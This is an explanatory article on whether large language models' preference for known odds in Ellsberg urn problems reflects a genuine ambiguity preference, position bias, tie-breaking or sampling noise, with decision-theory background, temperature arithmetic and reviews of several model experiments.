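# Ambiguity aversion in language models: preference or sampling noise?

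## What are ambiguity aversion, revealed preference and sampling noise?

Ambiguity aversion is a tendency to prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, in a way that no single set of probabilities can explain. Economists have studied it in people since 1961, when the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg published two thought experiments about urns of coloured balls. Researchers now offer large language models the same kind of bets, and many models choose the known odds, as most people do.

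A typical prompt describes two urns of 100 balls each. The known urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The unknown urn also holds only red and black balls, but the prompt does not give the mix. A red ball pays $100, and the model must answer A to draw from the known urn or B to draw from the unknown one. A model that answers A may answer B when the same prompt is run again, because the software picks each word at random from probabilities that the model computes. A majority of A answers could therefore reveal a preference of the sort economists ascribe to people, but it could also result from the random choice of words or from a consistent tendency that has little to do with odds.

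### Ellsberg's two problems

Ellsberg was arguing against subjective expected utility (SEU), a theory that the statistician Leonard Savage had published in 1954. Under SEU, a rational chooser assigns one personal probability to each way the world might turn out, and one utility, a number for how good it is, to each outcome. The value of a bet is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and the chooser takes the bet with the highest value. Pawitan and Lee (2021) point out in *On rereading Savage* that SEU treats the chance of heads on a fair coin and the chance that a particular politician wins re-election as the same kind of number. It therefore treats ambiguity, where the chooser does not know the probabilities, as risk, where the chooser does.

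Now let someone bet twice on the two urns, once on red and once on black, for $100 each time, choosing the urn on each occasion. Call p the chooser's probability that a ball from the unknown urn is red. In the known urn the probability is ½ for either colour. Taking the known urn for the bet on red means

½·u(100) + ½·u(0) > p·u(100) + (1 − p)·u(0),

where u(100) is the utility of winning and u(0) the utility of losing. The line simplifies to (½ − p)·(u(100) − u(0)) > 0. Winning is better than losing, so p must be less than ½. For the bet on black, the unknown urn wins with probability 1 − p, and the same steps give 1 − p < ½, so p must be more than ½. No number is both.

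Eichberger and Pirner (2018), in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space*, go through the same algebra and note that the actual utilities make no difference, as long as winning is better than losing. A dislike of risk therefore cannot explain the choices. The contradiction requires both choices, because someone who suspects that the unknown urn is short of red balls has a good reason to bet on red in the known urn, which is consistent with SEU. The Ellsberg pattern consists of choosing the known odds both times, so an experiment that asks only about red cannot distinguish ambiguity aversion from a suspicion about red.

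Ellsberg's other, more famous problem uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The chooser first picks between a bet on red and one on black, then between a bet on "red or yellow" and one on "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
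| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

Most people pick red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. If b and y are the chooser's probabilities of black and yellow, which must add up to 2/3, the first choice implies b < 1/3. The second implies b + y > 1/3 + y, which simplifies to b > 1/3, so again no single assignment of probabilities fits both choices.

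The table also shows that the axiom violated is Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a payoff that is the same whichever bet one takes should not affect the choice between them. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a $100 prize for yellow added to both bets, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described ambiguity aversion as "deliberate and orderly". Laboratory experiments of the period also recorded careless and even random choices, so to study deliberate ones he preferred to pose hypothetical problems to people who had time to think and could change their answers. After reflection, some of them, including Savage himself, kept their choices and gave up Savage's axioms.

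### A rule that fits the choices

A chooser can violate subjective expected utility (SEU) and still follow a consistent rule. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for one such rule, maxmin expected utility. The chooser considers a set of plausible probabilities instead of a single one, values each bet at its lowest expected utility across that set, and picks the bet with the highest value.

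Suppose, for simplicity, that utility is measured in dollars and that the chooser thinks the unknown urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls. The worst case for a bet on red is 30 red balls, which makes the bet worth $30. The worst case for a bet on black is 70 red balls and 30 black ones, which makes that bet worth $30 too. With the known urn, either bet is worth $50, so the chooser picks the known urn both times. These choices are consistent because the worst case for red and the worst case for black are different mixes of balls.

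The rule also measures how strong the attitude is. This chooser would be indifferent between the unknown urn and a known urn with 30 winning balls, and would prefer the unknown urn if the known one had only 29. The matching probability is the known chance of winning at which the chooser is indifferent, here 30%. It would be 50% for someone who treats the two colours as equally likely and is neutral towards ambiguity.

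Maxmin is an extreme case. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, compares it with the older Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. If the case of 30 red balls gets three quarters of the weight and the case of 70 gets one quarter, the bet on red is worth $40. With equal weights, its value returns to $50 and the aversion disappears. On this account, ambiguity aversion comes in degrees, which an experimenter can measure by varying the known odds.

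### How often people choose this way

The usual human benchmark comes from a review of 39 experimental studies by the economists Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets. Eichberger and Pirner report that the review found a median of 59% of subjects averse to ambiguity. An earlier version of the review, in Oechssler and Roomets's *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (2014), covered 40 studies and found shares from 8% to 93%, with a mean of 56.6%.

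Some of those subjects may have had no preference between the urns. Anyone who thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn is indifferent, and might choose the known urn just to break the tie. In Oechssler and Roomets, the average share drops to 51.2% among studies that checked for a strict preference, for example by offering a higher prize on the ambiguous bet.

Their experiment broke the tie by changing the number of marbles. In one version the urn held 30 marbles, of which 9 were green and 21 were yellow or blue in unknown proportion. Each student made one choice, between green and one of the other two colours. A student who assumes the 21 are evenly split expects 10.5 of each and should choose the other colour, so a student who takes green is giving up a better chance for a known one. Roughly 40% of students were averse to ambiguity, and about 25% chose the ambiguous colour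 when an even split favoured green or otherwise showed a taste for unknown odds. Ties matter for machines too, because a chooser with no attitude to ambiguity and a fixed way of breaking ties would produce the Ellsberg pattern every time.

Binmore and colleagues found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect in people. They varied the share of red cards in a deck to find where each subject became indifferent. Treating the unknown colours as equally likely predicted the choices substantially better than maxmin or the Hurwicz criterion did. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) reports that 18 of 27 subjects made an Ellsberg-type choice that no classical model of ambiguity aversion allows. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference*, suspects that people are avoiding a bet against a better-informed experimenter. The 59% figure is therefore a fair benchmark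 for how common the pattern is among people, but weak evidence about its cause.

### Revealed preference

A revealed preference is a preference that economists infer from choices, because nobody observes preferences directly.

Pawitan and Lee illustrate the idea with a betting game that dates from the 1920s and 1930s. John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if a certain politician wins re-election. Patrick then decides whether John must buy the ticket from him or sell it to him at that price. If John thinks the chance is 25%, he should name $25, because he might have to overpay at a higher price or sell for too little at a lower one. The price therefore reveals his probability, even if he didn't know the number beforehand and couldn't have stated it. The method is attractive for language models partly because it requires no introspection, though philosophers disagree about whether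 choices alone are ever enough.

A single choice reveals very little, so revealed preference methods test whether many choices are consistent with each other. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to choices under ambiguity. Its 154 subjects repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in one of three states of the world. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown split. The prices changed from round to round. A subject who buys bundle X when bundle Y was affordable, and later buys Y when X would have cost less, has contradicted herself. If a subject's choices contain no such contradiction, either directly or through a chain of other bundles, then some utility function exists that all of them maximise.

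Only 20 of the 154 subjects passed perfectly, and none fitted SEU perfectly. Economists measure how inconsistent the other 134 were rather than conclude that they have no preferences. They calculate how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradictions and express the result as a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means a subject wastes up to a tenth of her budget through inconsistency. By this measure, the subjects were as consistent under ambiguity as people in a matching experiment were under risk.

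Dembo and colleagues also construct a version of the Ellsberg pattern for this setting, a pair of purchases that no single set of probabilities can explain. The pair passes the basic consistency test, because neither bundle was affordable when the subject bought the other, and maxmin can explain it. Among the actual subjects, aversion was mild on average and far from universal. A model that weights the worst and best cases was the better fit for 42.9% of them, and a model with one fixed set of probabilities was the better fit for 44.8%.

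As in humans, the Ellsberg pattern in a language model is evidence against subjective expected utility (SEU), but not against having preferences. A few inconsistent answers don't by themselves show that a model lacks preferences either, since hardly any human subject is fully consistent.

### How a language model answers "A or B"

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, also called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

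P(i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, T is a setting called the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities.

When A and B are the only serious candidates, how often the model picks each depends only on the gap between their scores divided by the temperature. If A scores one point higher than B, the model answers A about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. If the scores are equal, the split is even at every temperature.

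Temperature zero means greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the highest-scoring token. This removes the random draw but hides how close the options' probabilities were. A model that gives A a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both answer A every time.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token of those steps is drawn at random, and the final choice depends on the text written so far. Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning texts support the known urn and lead to answer A with probability 99%, while the other 30% support the unknown urn and lead to A with probability 1%. The model answers A about 70% of the time overall, yet the last step of any single run looks almost certain. To measure how firmly the model favours an option, a researcher therefore has to run the whole process many times rather than rely on the final token's scores.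 Temperature also affects which arguments get written, so changing it does more than sharpen or flatten the final choice.

Economists also use this formula to describe noisy choosers, with the expected utility of each bet in place of a token's score. *From Insurance to Urns* (Helzner, 2026) applies it to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and to Anthropic's Claude. Each model faced 100 choices among urn gambles, in three different orders and at five temperatures, for 1,500 answers per model. The paper measures each model's sensitivity, alpha, which is high when the answers concentrate on the gamble with the greatest expected utility. In earlier pilots, which involved sorting insurance claims and did not test ambiguity, GPT-4o's alpha fell as the temperature rose, while Claude showed no comparable pattern. The noise in a model's decisions therefore need not track its temperature setting.

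Many of the urns in that study have unknown mixes, but Helzner says explicitly that it does not test ambiguity aversion. The analysis assigns each colour a single probability and pools all the gambles together. If a model avoided unknown odds, the effect would be absorbed into alpha and could not be separated from ordinary noise.

### Three explanations for the same answers

Sampling noise is variation between answers to the same prompt that comes only from the random draw of tokens. If a model is equally likely to choose either urn, eight known-urn answers out of ten is luck, and a few hundred more samples will bring the share back towards half.

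A lean is a systematic tilt of the choice probabilities towards one option, whatever its cause, and it becomes clearer with more runs. For example, a model may favour whichever option is labelled A. If the prompt always gives that label to the known urn, the model will tend to choose the known urn both when betting on red and when betting on black. If the labels are swapped, the same model will seem to prefer the unknown urn. This position bias is the simplest example of a steady lean that is not a preference about odds. A habit of breaking ties towards the known urn is harder to detect because it persists when the labels are swapped. It disappears only when the unknown urn becomes a slightly better bet.

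A preference for known odds would also appear in the data as a lean, but one that depends on the odds. The maxmin chooser with the 30-to-70 range switches to the unknown urn once the known urn holds fewer than 30 winning balls, whatever the labels, the winning colour or the wording of the question. A model could have both this preference and a bias toward the letter A, and at any temperature above zero its answers would also contain sampling noise. The percentage of known-urn answers alone is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

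## Do language models choose known odds over unknown odds?

Most of the language models tested choose known odds over unknown odds, and they do so more uniformly than people. The evidence comes from three urn experiments on models released between 2023 and 2025. These exclude Helzner's urn gambles, because they do not test ambiguity aversion.

The earliest experiment tested only GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024) gave it Ellsberg's 90-ball urn problem at temperature zero. GPT-4 chose to bet on red, which had a known 1/3 chance, over one of the two colours with unknown chances. In the second choice, it picked the bet with a known 2/3 chance, which completes the Ellsberg pattern.

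Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used the two-urn problem. They asked each model to choose an urn twice, first with a $20 prize for red and then with the same prize for black, and ran the prompt 100 times per model at temperature 0.5. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B all produced the Ellsberg pattern in every run. The study included five other questions about preferences, such as those involving losses and delayed payments, but none of them got the typical human answer from all four models every time.

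The fullest test is in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026). It covers small models with downloadable weights: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.1, and two versions of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo3-7B. The known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the unknown urn held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. A red ball from either urn paid the same prize, which changed from trial to trial. Most models chose the known urn in close to 100% of trials.

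| | Nobandegani and colleagues | Bini and colleagues | Tak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 | Four large models, plus eight smaller or older ones | Qwen3-4B and 8B, Llama 3.1, Olmo3-7B |
| Problem | One urn, three colours | Two urns | Two urns |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trials | Number not stated | 100 per model | Number not stated |
| Bets that test for the full Ellsberg pattern | Yes | Yes, in a single prompt | No, red only |
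| Order of options | Fixed | Fixed, known urn first | Random |
| Wording | One version, then one with added advice | One version | Several templates |
| Known odds ever the worse bet | No | No | No |
| Result | Ellsberg pattern | Ellsberg pattern in 100% of runs for the four large models | Known urn nearly always, with one apparent exception |

Tak and colleagues call this aversion far stronger than typical human levels. But the usual human figure of 59% is a share of people, while a model's score is a share of that one model's answers. A person who always picks the known urn would also score 100%. A closer comparison is the share of people who take the known odds in a given choice. Nobandegani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the three-colour urn in which 59.78% did so in the first choice and 71.51% in the second. Agreement among the four large models is also less surprising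 than it looks. If 59% of people are averse to ambiguity, four people picked at random will all be averse about 12% of the time, and models that learned from much the same text are not independent.

### How strong is the tendency?

Tak and colleagues used greedy decoding, so a model's answers differed only because the prompts differed. Sampling noise therefore cannot explain their result. But greedy decoding also hides how close each choice was, so a score of 100% does not show how strongly a model favours the known urn.

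Bini and colleagues did sample, but their settings also exaggerate any lean toward one answer. They used a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p cut-off of 0.9, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability passes 90% and discards the rest. Suppose a model would choose the known urn 75% of the time at temperature 1, which is odds of 3 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the software applies the temperature before the cut-off, as is usual, a model that starts even slightly above 75% can only choose the known urn. It would then do so 100 times out of 100, even though it would choose the unknown urn almost a quarter of the time at temperature 1 with no cut-off.

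Answers could still vary under these settings. On a bet with equal chances of winning $110 and losing $100, Claude 3 Opus declined in 66 runs and accepted in 34. Its tendency to choose the known urn was evidently stronger than its tendency to decline that bet, but the data give only a lower limit on how strong it was.

### Red only, or both colours?

Tak and colleagues offered prizes only for red, so their score cannot distinguish ambiguity aversion from a suspicion that the unknown urn is short of red balls. Bini and colleagues asked about both colours, which solves that problem, but they put both questions in one prompt. The model's first answer was therefore in its context when it wrote the second, and a model that tends to repeat its previous choice would produce a complete Ellsberg pattern after choosing the known urn once. The instructions told the model to treat the scenarios as completely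 separate, but Bini and colleagues did not test whether it did. Asking about each colour in a separate prompt would have removed the problem.

The answer format also matters. The model had to choose an urn, then state its confidence, then explain its choice in fewer than 50 words. Its explanation of the first choice could therefore influence the second choice but not the first.

### The order of the options

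In *Sparks of Rationality*, Olmo3-7B instruct, the version that answers without extended reasoning, chose the known urn about as often as the unknown one. Its choices largely followed the order in which the prompt listed the urns, so Tak and colleagues concluded that the model was failing to respond to the task rather than showing a neutral attitude to ambiguity.

It is easy to see how this happens. If each urn comes first in half of the trials, the overall share of known-urn choices is

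½ × (share when the known urn is first) + ½ × (share when it is second).

A model that always takes the first option chooses the urn with known odds 100% of the time when it is listed first and 0% when it is listed second, which averages 50%. A model that picks at random also averages 50%, but its share is 50% in both orders. Randomizing the order stops position bias from looking like ambiguity aversion, but the bias then looks like neutrality unless the researcher reports the share for each order separately.

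The same formula makes the high scores more convincing, because position bias alone cannot produce a score near 100% in this design. A model that chooses the known urn in 95% of trials must choose it at least 90% of the time when it comes second, since the rate when it comes first cannot exceed 100%.

In the experiment by Bini and colleagues, the known urn was always the first option, so a habit of choosing the first option could look like ambiguity aversion. Their other results make such a general habit unlikely in the four large models. One question with the same two-part format offered a 50% chance of $1,000 as the first option and a certain $500 as the second. The two are worth the same on average, and all four models chose the second option in every run. That question is about risk, so it doesn't show what the models would choose if the urns were swapped.

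Research on risk suggests that Olmo3 instruct is part of a wider pattern. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models on gambles described either by stated odds or by a history of outcomes. Conversational models were sensitive to the order of the options, while reasoning models were not. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key factor in this difference. Randomizing the order of the options is therefore most important in urn experiments on models that answer immediately.

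### Larger prizes and induced sadness

Tak and colleagues also asked whether sadness and the size of the prize affect ambiguity aversion in models. Earlier studies had found that people avoid ambiguity more when the stakes are higher and less when they are sad.

Neither subjective expected utility (SEU) nor maxmin predicts that the size of the prize will change which urn a chooser picks, because both urns pay the same amount. An effect of stakes would need another explanation, and it is hard to detect in a model that already chooses the known urn almost every time, because that rate has little room to rise.

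The researchers induced sadness in two ways. In-context priming adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to act as someone who feels sad, with a word such as "highly" to set the intensity. Representation-level steering changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. They found a direction in those activations that distinguishes sad text from neutral text, scaled it to a standard length, multiplied it by a coefficient and added the result at chosen layers while the model wrote. For Qwen3-4B, they used layers 25 and 26 and a coefficient of 35 in the main tests.

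The two methods had opposite effects on Qwen3-4B. Telling it to act sad made it choose the known urn slightly more often, contrary to the human finding, and the rate stayed near the maximum however intense the wording was. Steering its activations made it choose the known urn less often, especially when the prize was large, and a higher coefficient produced a bigger shift. Steering also made the thinking version of Olmo3-7B choose the known urn less often. Qwen3-8B's results were erratic and varied considerably depending on whether its reasoning was switched on.

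Tak and colleagues describe the shift under steering as a move towards ambiguity neutrality. That reading is uncertain because a model that loses track of the question also drifts towards 50%, as Olmo3 instruct shows. In their tests on risk, large steering coefficients made Qwen3-4B less responsive to differences in expected value. In one of their sample texts, Qwen3-8B, steered strongly towards fear, is choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow and repeatedly switches between thinking it should name the better option and thinking it should name the worse one. However, the steered Qwen3-4B still responded to the size of the prize in the urn task, which a model that ignored the question would not do. Reporting the known-urn share separately for each order of the options would help distinguish the two explanations.

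### Known odds at no cost

In all three experiments, choosing the known odds didn't lower the expected winnings, so a model with no attitude to ambiguity could have chosen them to break a tie. The GPT-4 results fit this explanation well. Besides Ellsberg's problem, Nobandegani and colleagues gave the model two problems based on the work of the economist Maurice Allais, in which all the odds are known but most people still violate expected utility theory. In one of them, people choose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and then between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so an expected utility maximiser should choose the same prize both times. Only 20% of people took the $4,000 gamble in the first pair, while 65% took it in the second. GPT-4 took it in both, after working out that its expected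 value was higher each time ($3,200 against $3,000, and $800 against $750). It was equally consistent in the other Allais problem.

One option has the higher expected value in each of those choices, but in Ellsberg's problem the options tie if the unknown balls are assumed to be evenly split. A chooser that maximises expected value and breaks ties in favour of known odds would therefore pass Allais's tests and fail Ellsberg's, as GPT-4 did.

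GPT-4's written reasoning is mixed evidence. Its explanation for the first choice was that the uncertain colour might have no balls, making red the safer bet. That resembles the worst-case reasoning of maxmin. Its explanation for the second choice was that the bet with exactly 60 winning balls gave a higher chance of winning because the number was always 60. This is a mistake, since the other bet could have anywhere from 30 to 90 winning balls. Because of the mistake, Nobandegani and colleagues caution against interpreting the choices as ambiguity aversion. They also note that GPT-4's training data may have included the problem, and that the model's answers varied between runs even at temperature zero, although each reported choice was more frequent than chance would explain.

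GPT-4 chose differently when the researchers added a form of the sure-thing principle to the prompt. It removed the shared colour from the second pair of bets, which left the first pair again, and chose the bet that included red both times. These choices satisfy SEU, and the second meant accepting unknown odds. A tie-breaking habit would change this easily, but so might a genuine preference in someone who found the principle persuasive. More general advice had less effect in the experiments by Bini and colleagues. Telling models to act as rational investors who follow expected utility reduced human-like answers by about four percentage points. That figure is an average over twelve models and six preference questions, only one of which was about the urns.

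Qwen3-4B shows the same combination as GPT-4. Tak and colleagues found that, with reasoning enabled, the model switched sharply from a sure payment to a gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value became higher, and that it gave gains and losses roughly equal weight. A model that follows expected value so closely on known odds may have no other basis for choosing between urns that are equally good.

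A model that favors one of two equally valuable options may or may not keep favoring it when the other is worth more. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure payment. When the two had the same expected value, most models took the gamble in only 10.8% to 38.1% of trials. When the gamble was worth more, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and three other models took it in at least 94.3% of trials, but Llama 4 Maverick took it in only 31.9%. The urn experiments only offer bets of equal value, so they can't show whether any preference for known odds would persist if the bet with unknown odds were worth more.

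Researchers already measure attitudes to risk in a way that avoids this problem. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offers nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, a series of choices between a safe and a risky option to find where each model is indifferent. The safe option is always a certain outcome, so the results do not cover ambiguity. None of the three urn experiments took the equivalent measurement for ambiguity, which is each model's matching probability.

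## What can random sampling create, and what can it not?

Random sampling makes a model's answers vary, and it can produce the Ellsberg pattern by chance in a single pair of answers. It cannot produce a steady majority for the known urn unless the model's probabilities already favour that urn. But the sampling settings can make the model choose an urn every time even when its probability is only very slightly higher. This matters in urn experiments, where the two bets have the same expected value and the model may favour one only slightly.

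### Can luck explain 95 answers out of 100?

Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either urn, and a researcher runs the same prompt 100 times. The number of known-urn answers then varies like the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, falling between 40 and 60 in about 96% of such experiments. The chance of 95 or more is about 6 in 10²³, so a researcher who sees 95 can rule out equal odds. That result is consistent with a probability of about 89% to 98% of choosing the known urn on each run.

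Small samples are much less informative. In ten runs, a model that chooses between two urns with equal probability has about an 11% chance of picking one of them at least eight times. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

This calculation assumes that each run is a separate random draw. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so 100 runs of one prompt are closer to one observation than to 100, and only changing the prompt adds information. Tak and colleagues did vary the prompt, and most of their models still chose the known urn nearly every time. If the known urn had scored higher in half of the prompts and the unknown urn in the other half, the share of known-urn choices would have been near 50%.

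### How temperature magnifies a lean

When a model answers with one token and only two tokens are plausible, the softmax formula reduces to

P(known) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/T)),

where the gap is the score of the known urn minus the score of the unknown urn, and T is the temperature. The table gives the share of known-urn answers for four gaps.

| Score gap | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 | Greedy decoding |
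|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | decided by the software's tie-break |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 51% | 52.5% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 73% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Temperature changes the size of the majority in each row but never which option holds it. A gap of 0.2 is barely visible at temperature 1 but looks like a clear tendency at temperature 0.2. Under greedy decoding, it looks the same as a gap of 2.

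The formula also works backwards:

gap = T × ln(P / (1 − P)).

A share of 73% at temperature 0.2 therefore implies a gap of 0.2, which would produce a share of only 55% at temperature 1. The conversion works only if the software samples from the full distribution, without a cut-off that discards unlikely tokens. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment on the two-player game matching pennies, notes that switching off such cut-offs preserves the full distribution.

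Even without a cut-off, a unanimous result gives only a lower limit on the probability of that choice. If a model chooses the known urn 100 times out of 100 at temperature 0.5, its probability of choosing that urn is very likely above 97%, which corresponds to at least 85% at temperature 1.

At low temperatures, researchers do need fewer runs to detect which option a model leans toward. At temperature 1, a researcher needs nearly 800 runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% share from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. At temperature 0.2, the same logit gap produces a 73% share, and about 35 runs are enough.

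When the software makes the model's probabilities available, reading them directly avoids the trade-off. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares this method with sampling in a simulated shopping task that does not involve ambiguity. It recorded how often a model bought Pampers at 31 cents over 1,000 runs at each temperature, along with the model's underlying probabilities. At temperature 1 the two averages were nearly identical, but sampling made the choices vary much more from run to run than the probabilities did.

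*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) goes further and treats the scores as utilities, with temperature setting the size of the random part. The arithmetic here doesn't depend on that interpretation, because a gap of 0.2 between scores has the same effect on the answers whether it comes from ambiguity aversion or a bias toward the letter A.

### When the bets are equal, the smallest gap decides

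Suppose a model's scores depend mainly on expected value, but the label A adds 0.02 to the score of whichever option carries it. If one bet's expected value gives it a two-point lead, the label makes no practical difference. If the bets have the same expected value, only the label separates their scores, so the model chooses option A every time under greedy decoding.

Urn experiments that offer equal bets and use greedy decoding therefore let even a tiny influence determine the answer. That influence could be a weak but genuine preference for known odds, a familiar phrase in the prompt, or an option's position in the list. Randomizing the labels and the order rules out only some of these possibilities.

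Even at temperature zero, rounding can change which token ranks first when the top two scores are nearly equal. Computers store scores with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order often depends on how many requests the software is processing together.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one fixed prompt through Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the urn experiment by Tak and colleagues. The prompt was run under greedy decoding, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output differed from the original at the 58th token. The other three batches reproduced the original exactly. This example shows that batching can change the output under greedy decoding, but not how often it does.

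If a model answers "A" or "B" immediately, rounding can change its answer only when the two scores are almost exactly tied. Rounding is more likely to affect a reasoning model's answer, because a near-tie can occur at any point in a long text, and one different word can change the rest of the argument. Rounding may explain why GPT-4's answers to Ellsberg's problem varied at temperature zero.

### Temperature can reverse the majority when a model reasons first

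Changing the temperature is guaranteed not to change which answer a model favors only if each answer is a single token. When a model writes out its reasoning, several texts can lead to the same answer, and the most likely text may not lead to the most likely answer.

Suppose a model can begin its reasoning with one of three tokens. The first has a probability of 40% at temperature 1 and always leads to the known urn. The other two have 30% each and always lead to the unknown urn. The model then chooses the known urn 40% of the time at temperature 1, 47% at 0.5, and 68% at 0.2. Greedy decoding always picks the first token, so the share is 100%.

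This model usually chooses the unknown urn when it samples freely, but it would get a perfect score for ambiguity aversion under greedy decoding. Nobody has shown that this happens with urns, and it could explain the results of Tak and colleagues only if it recurred across many versions of the prompt. The possibility is still a reason to run reasoning models at their normal temperature as well as at zero.

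### How often does noise produce the Ellsberg pattern?

The Ellsberg pattern depends on two answers, and randomness can affect each one. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either urn each time, and a researcher asks about red and black in separate prompts. The four combinations of answers are then equally likely. The model chooses the known urn both times in 25% of pairs, which is the Ellsberg pattern, and the unknown urn both times in another 25%, which is its mirror image. The remaining half of the pairs are consistent with subjective expected utility (SEU).

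A chooser with definite beliefs can also produce the pattern by mistake. Suppose an SEU chooser, neutral towards ambiguity, suspects that the unknown urn is short of red balls. It should choose the known urn for the bet on red and the unknown urn for the bet on black. Let e₁ and e₂ be its error rates on the first and second questions. It shows the Ellsberg pattern when it errs only on the second, with probability (1 − e₁)·e₂, and the mirror image when it errs only on the first, with probability e₁·(1 − e₂).

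If a chooser with no attitude to ambiguity has error rates of 5% and 30% on the two choices in a pair, the Ellsberg pattern appears in 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of pairs and the mirror image in 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%. A researcher could easily mistake this for ambiguity aversion, because the Ellsberg pattern is about eight times as common as its opposite.

| Chooser | Ellsberg pattern | Mirror image | Consistent with SEU |
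|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| SEU chooser, 10% errors on both questions | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| SEU chooser, 5% errors on the first and 30% on the second | 28.5% | 3.5% | 68% |
| Lean to the known urn, score gap 0.2, temperature 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| The same lean at temperature 0.2 | 53% | 7% | 39% |
| The same lean under greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting the mirror image's frequency from the pattern's does not always remove the noise. For the SEU chooser, the difference is e₂ − e₁, which is zero when the error rates are equal but 25 percentage points in the example. If the chooser instead suspected a shortage of black balls, the same error rates would make the mirror image more common than the pattern.

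Sampling noise alone would not make the error rates unequal. In the two-urn problem, if an SEU chooser gives red a probability p in the unknown urn, the two bets on red differ by ½ − p, and the two bets on black differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the three-colour problem, both pairs of bets differ by 1/3 − b, where b is the probability of black. If a model's scores followed expected utility, the score gaps would also be equal in size, and so would the error rates. The probability of the Ellsberg pattern would then be s(1 − s), where s is the chance of a correct answer, and could not exceed 25%.

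Unequal error rates therefore need a further cause, such as one question being harder than the other. In the three-colour problem, the second pair of bets may be harder because the chooser has to add up two colours. GPT-4's mistake about the number of winning balls was on that pair.

Examining each question separately helps expose this kind of error. The chooser with error rates of 5% and 30% picks the known urn 95% of the time for red but only 30% of the time for black. An SEU chooser with both error rates below 50% cannot pick the known urn most of the time on both questions. To match the unanimous results that Bini and colleagues obtained from four large models, it would have to get one of the two questions wrong almost every time, which is too consistent to be usefully called noise.

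Putting both questions in one prompt, as Bini and colleagues did, doesn't change that conclusion. If a model chooses its first answer at random, with equal probability, and always repeats it for the second, the Ellsberg pattern appears in 50% of pairs and its mirror image in the other 50%. Copying makes both patterns more common, but raising the Ellsberg pattern from 50% to 100% requires a bias in the first answer.

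Lowering the temperature also distinguishes sampling noise from a lean toward the known urn. For an SEU chooser with a score gap of 0.2, the Ellsberg pattern falls from 25% of pairs at temperature 1 to 20% at temperature 0.2 and none under greedy decoding. For a chooser that leans toward the known urn by the same amount on both questions, the pattern becomes more common. This comparison works only for models that answer immediately, because temperature can change the reasoning of models that reason before answering.

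### How much of the noise in real choices comes from temperature?

These formulas treat the random draw as the only source of noise. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) provides some evidence on whether that is realistic. It compares the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an urn task with their choices in an insurance triage task. In the insurance task, the model chooses which of several claims to send for investigation, and the outcome depends on how many of the two investigators agree that the claim deserved it. Neither task tested ambiguity aversion.

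The urn task in *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) uses 30 gambles with prizes from $0 to $3. Eight give the number of balls of every colour, twelve give partial information such as "at least" or "at most", and ten give the number for only one colour. The model first writes a short assessment of each gamble. In a separate call, it then uses those assessments to choose among two to four gambles.

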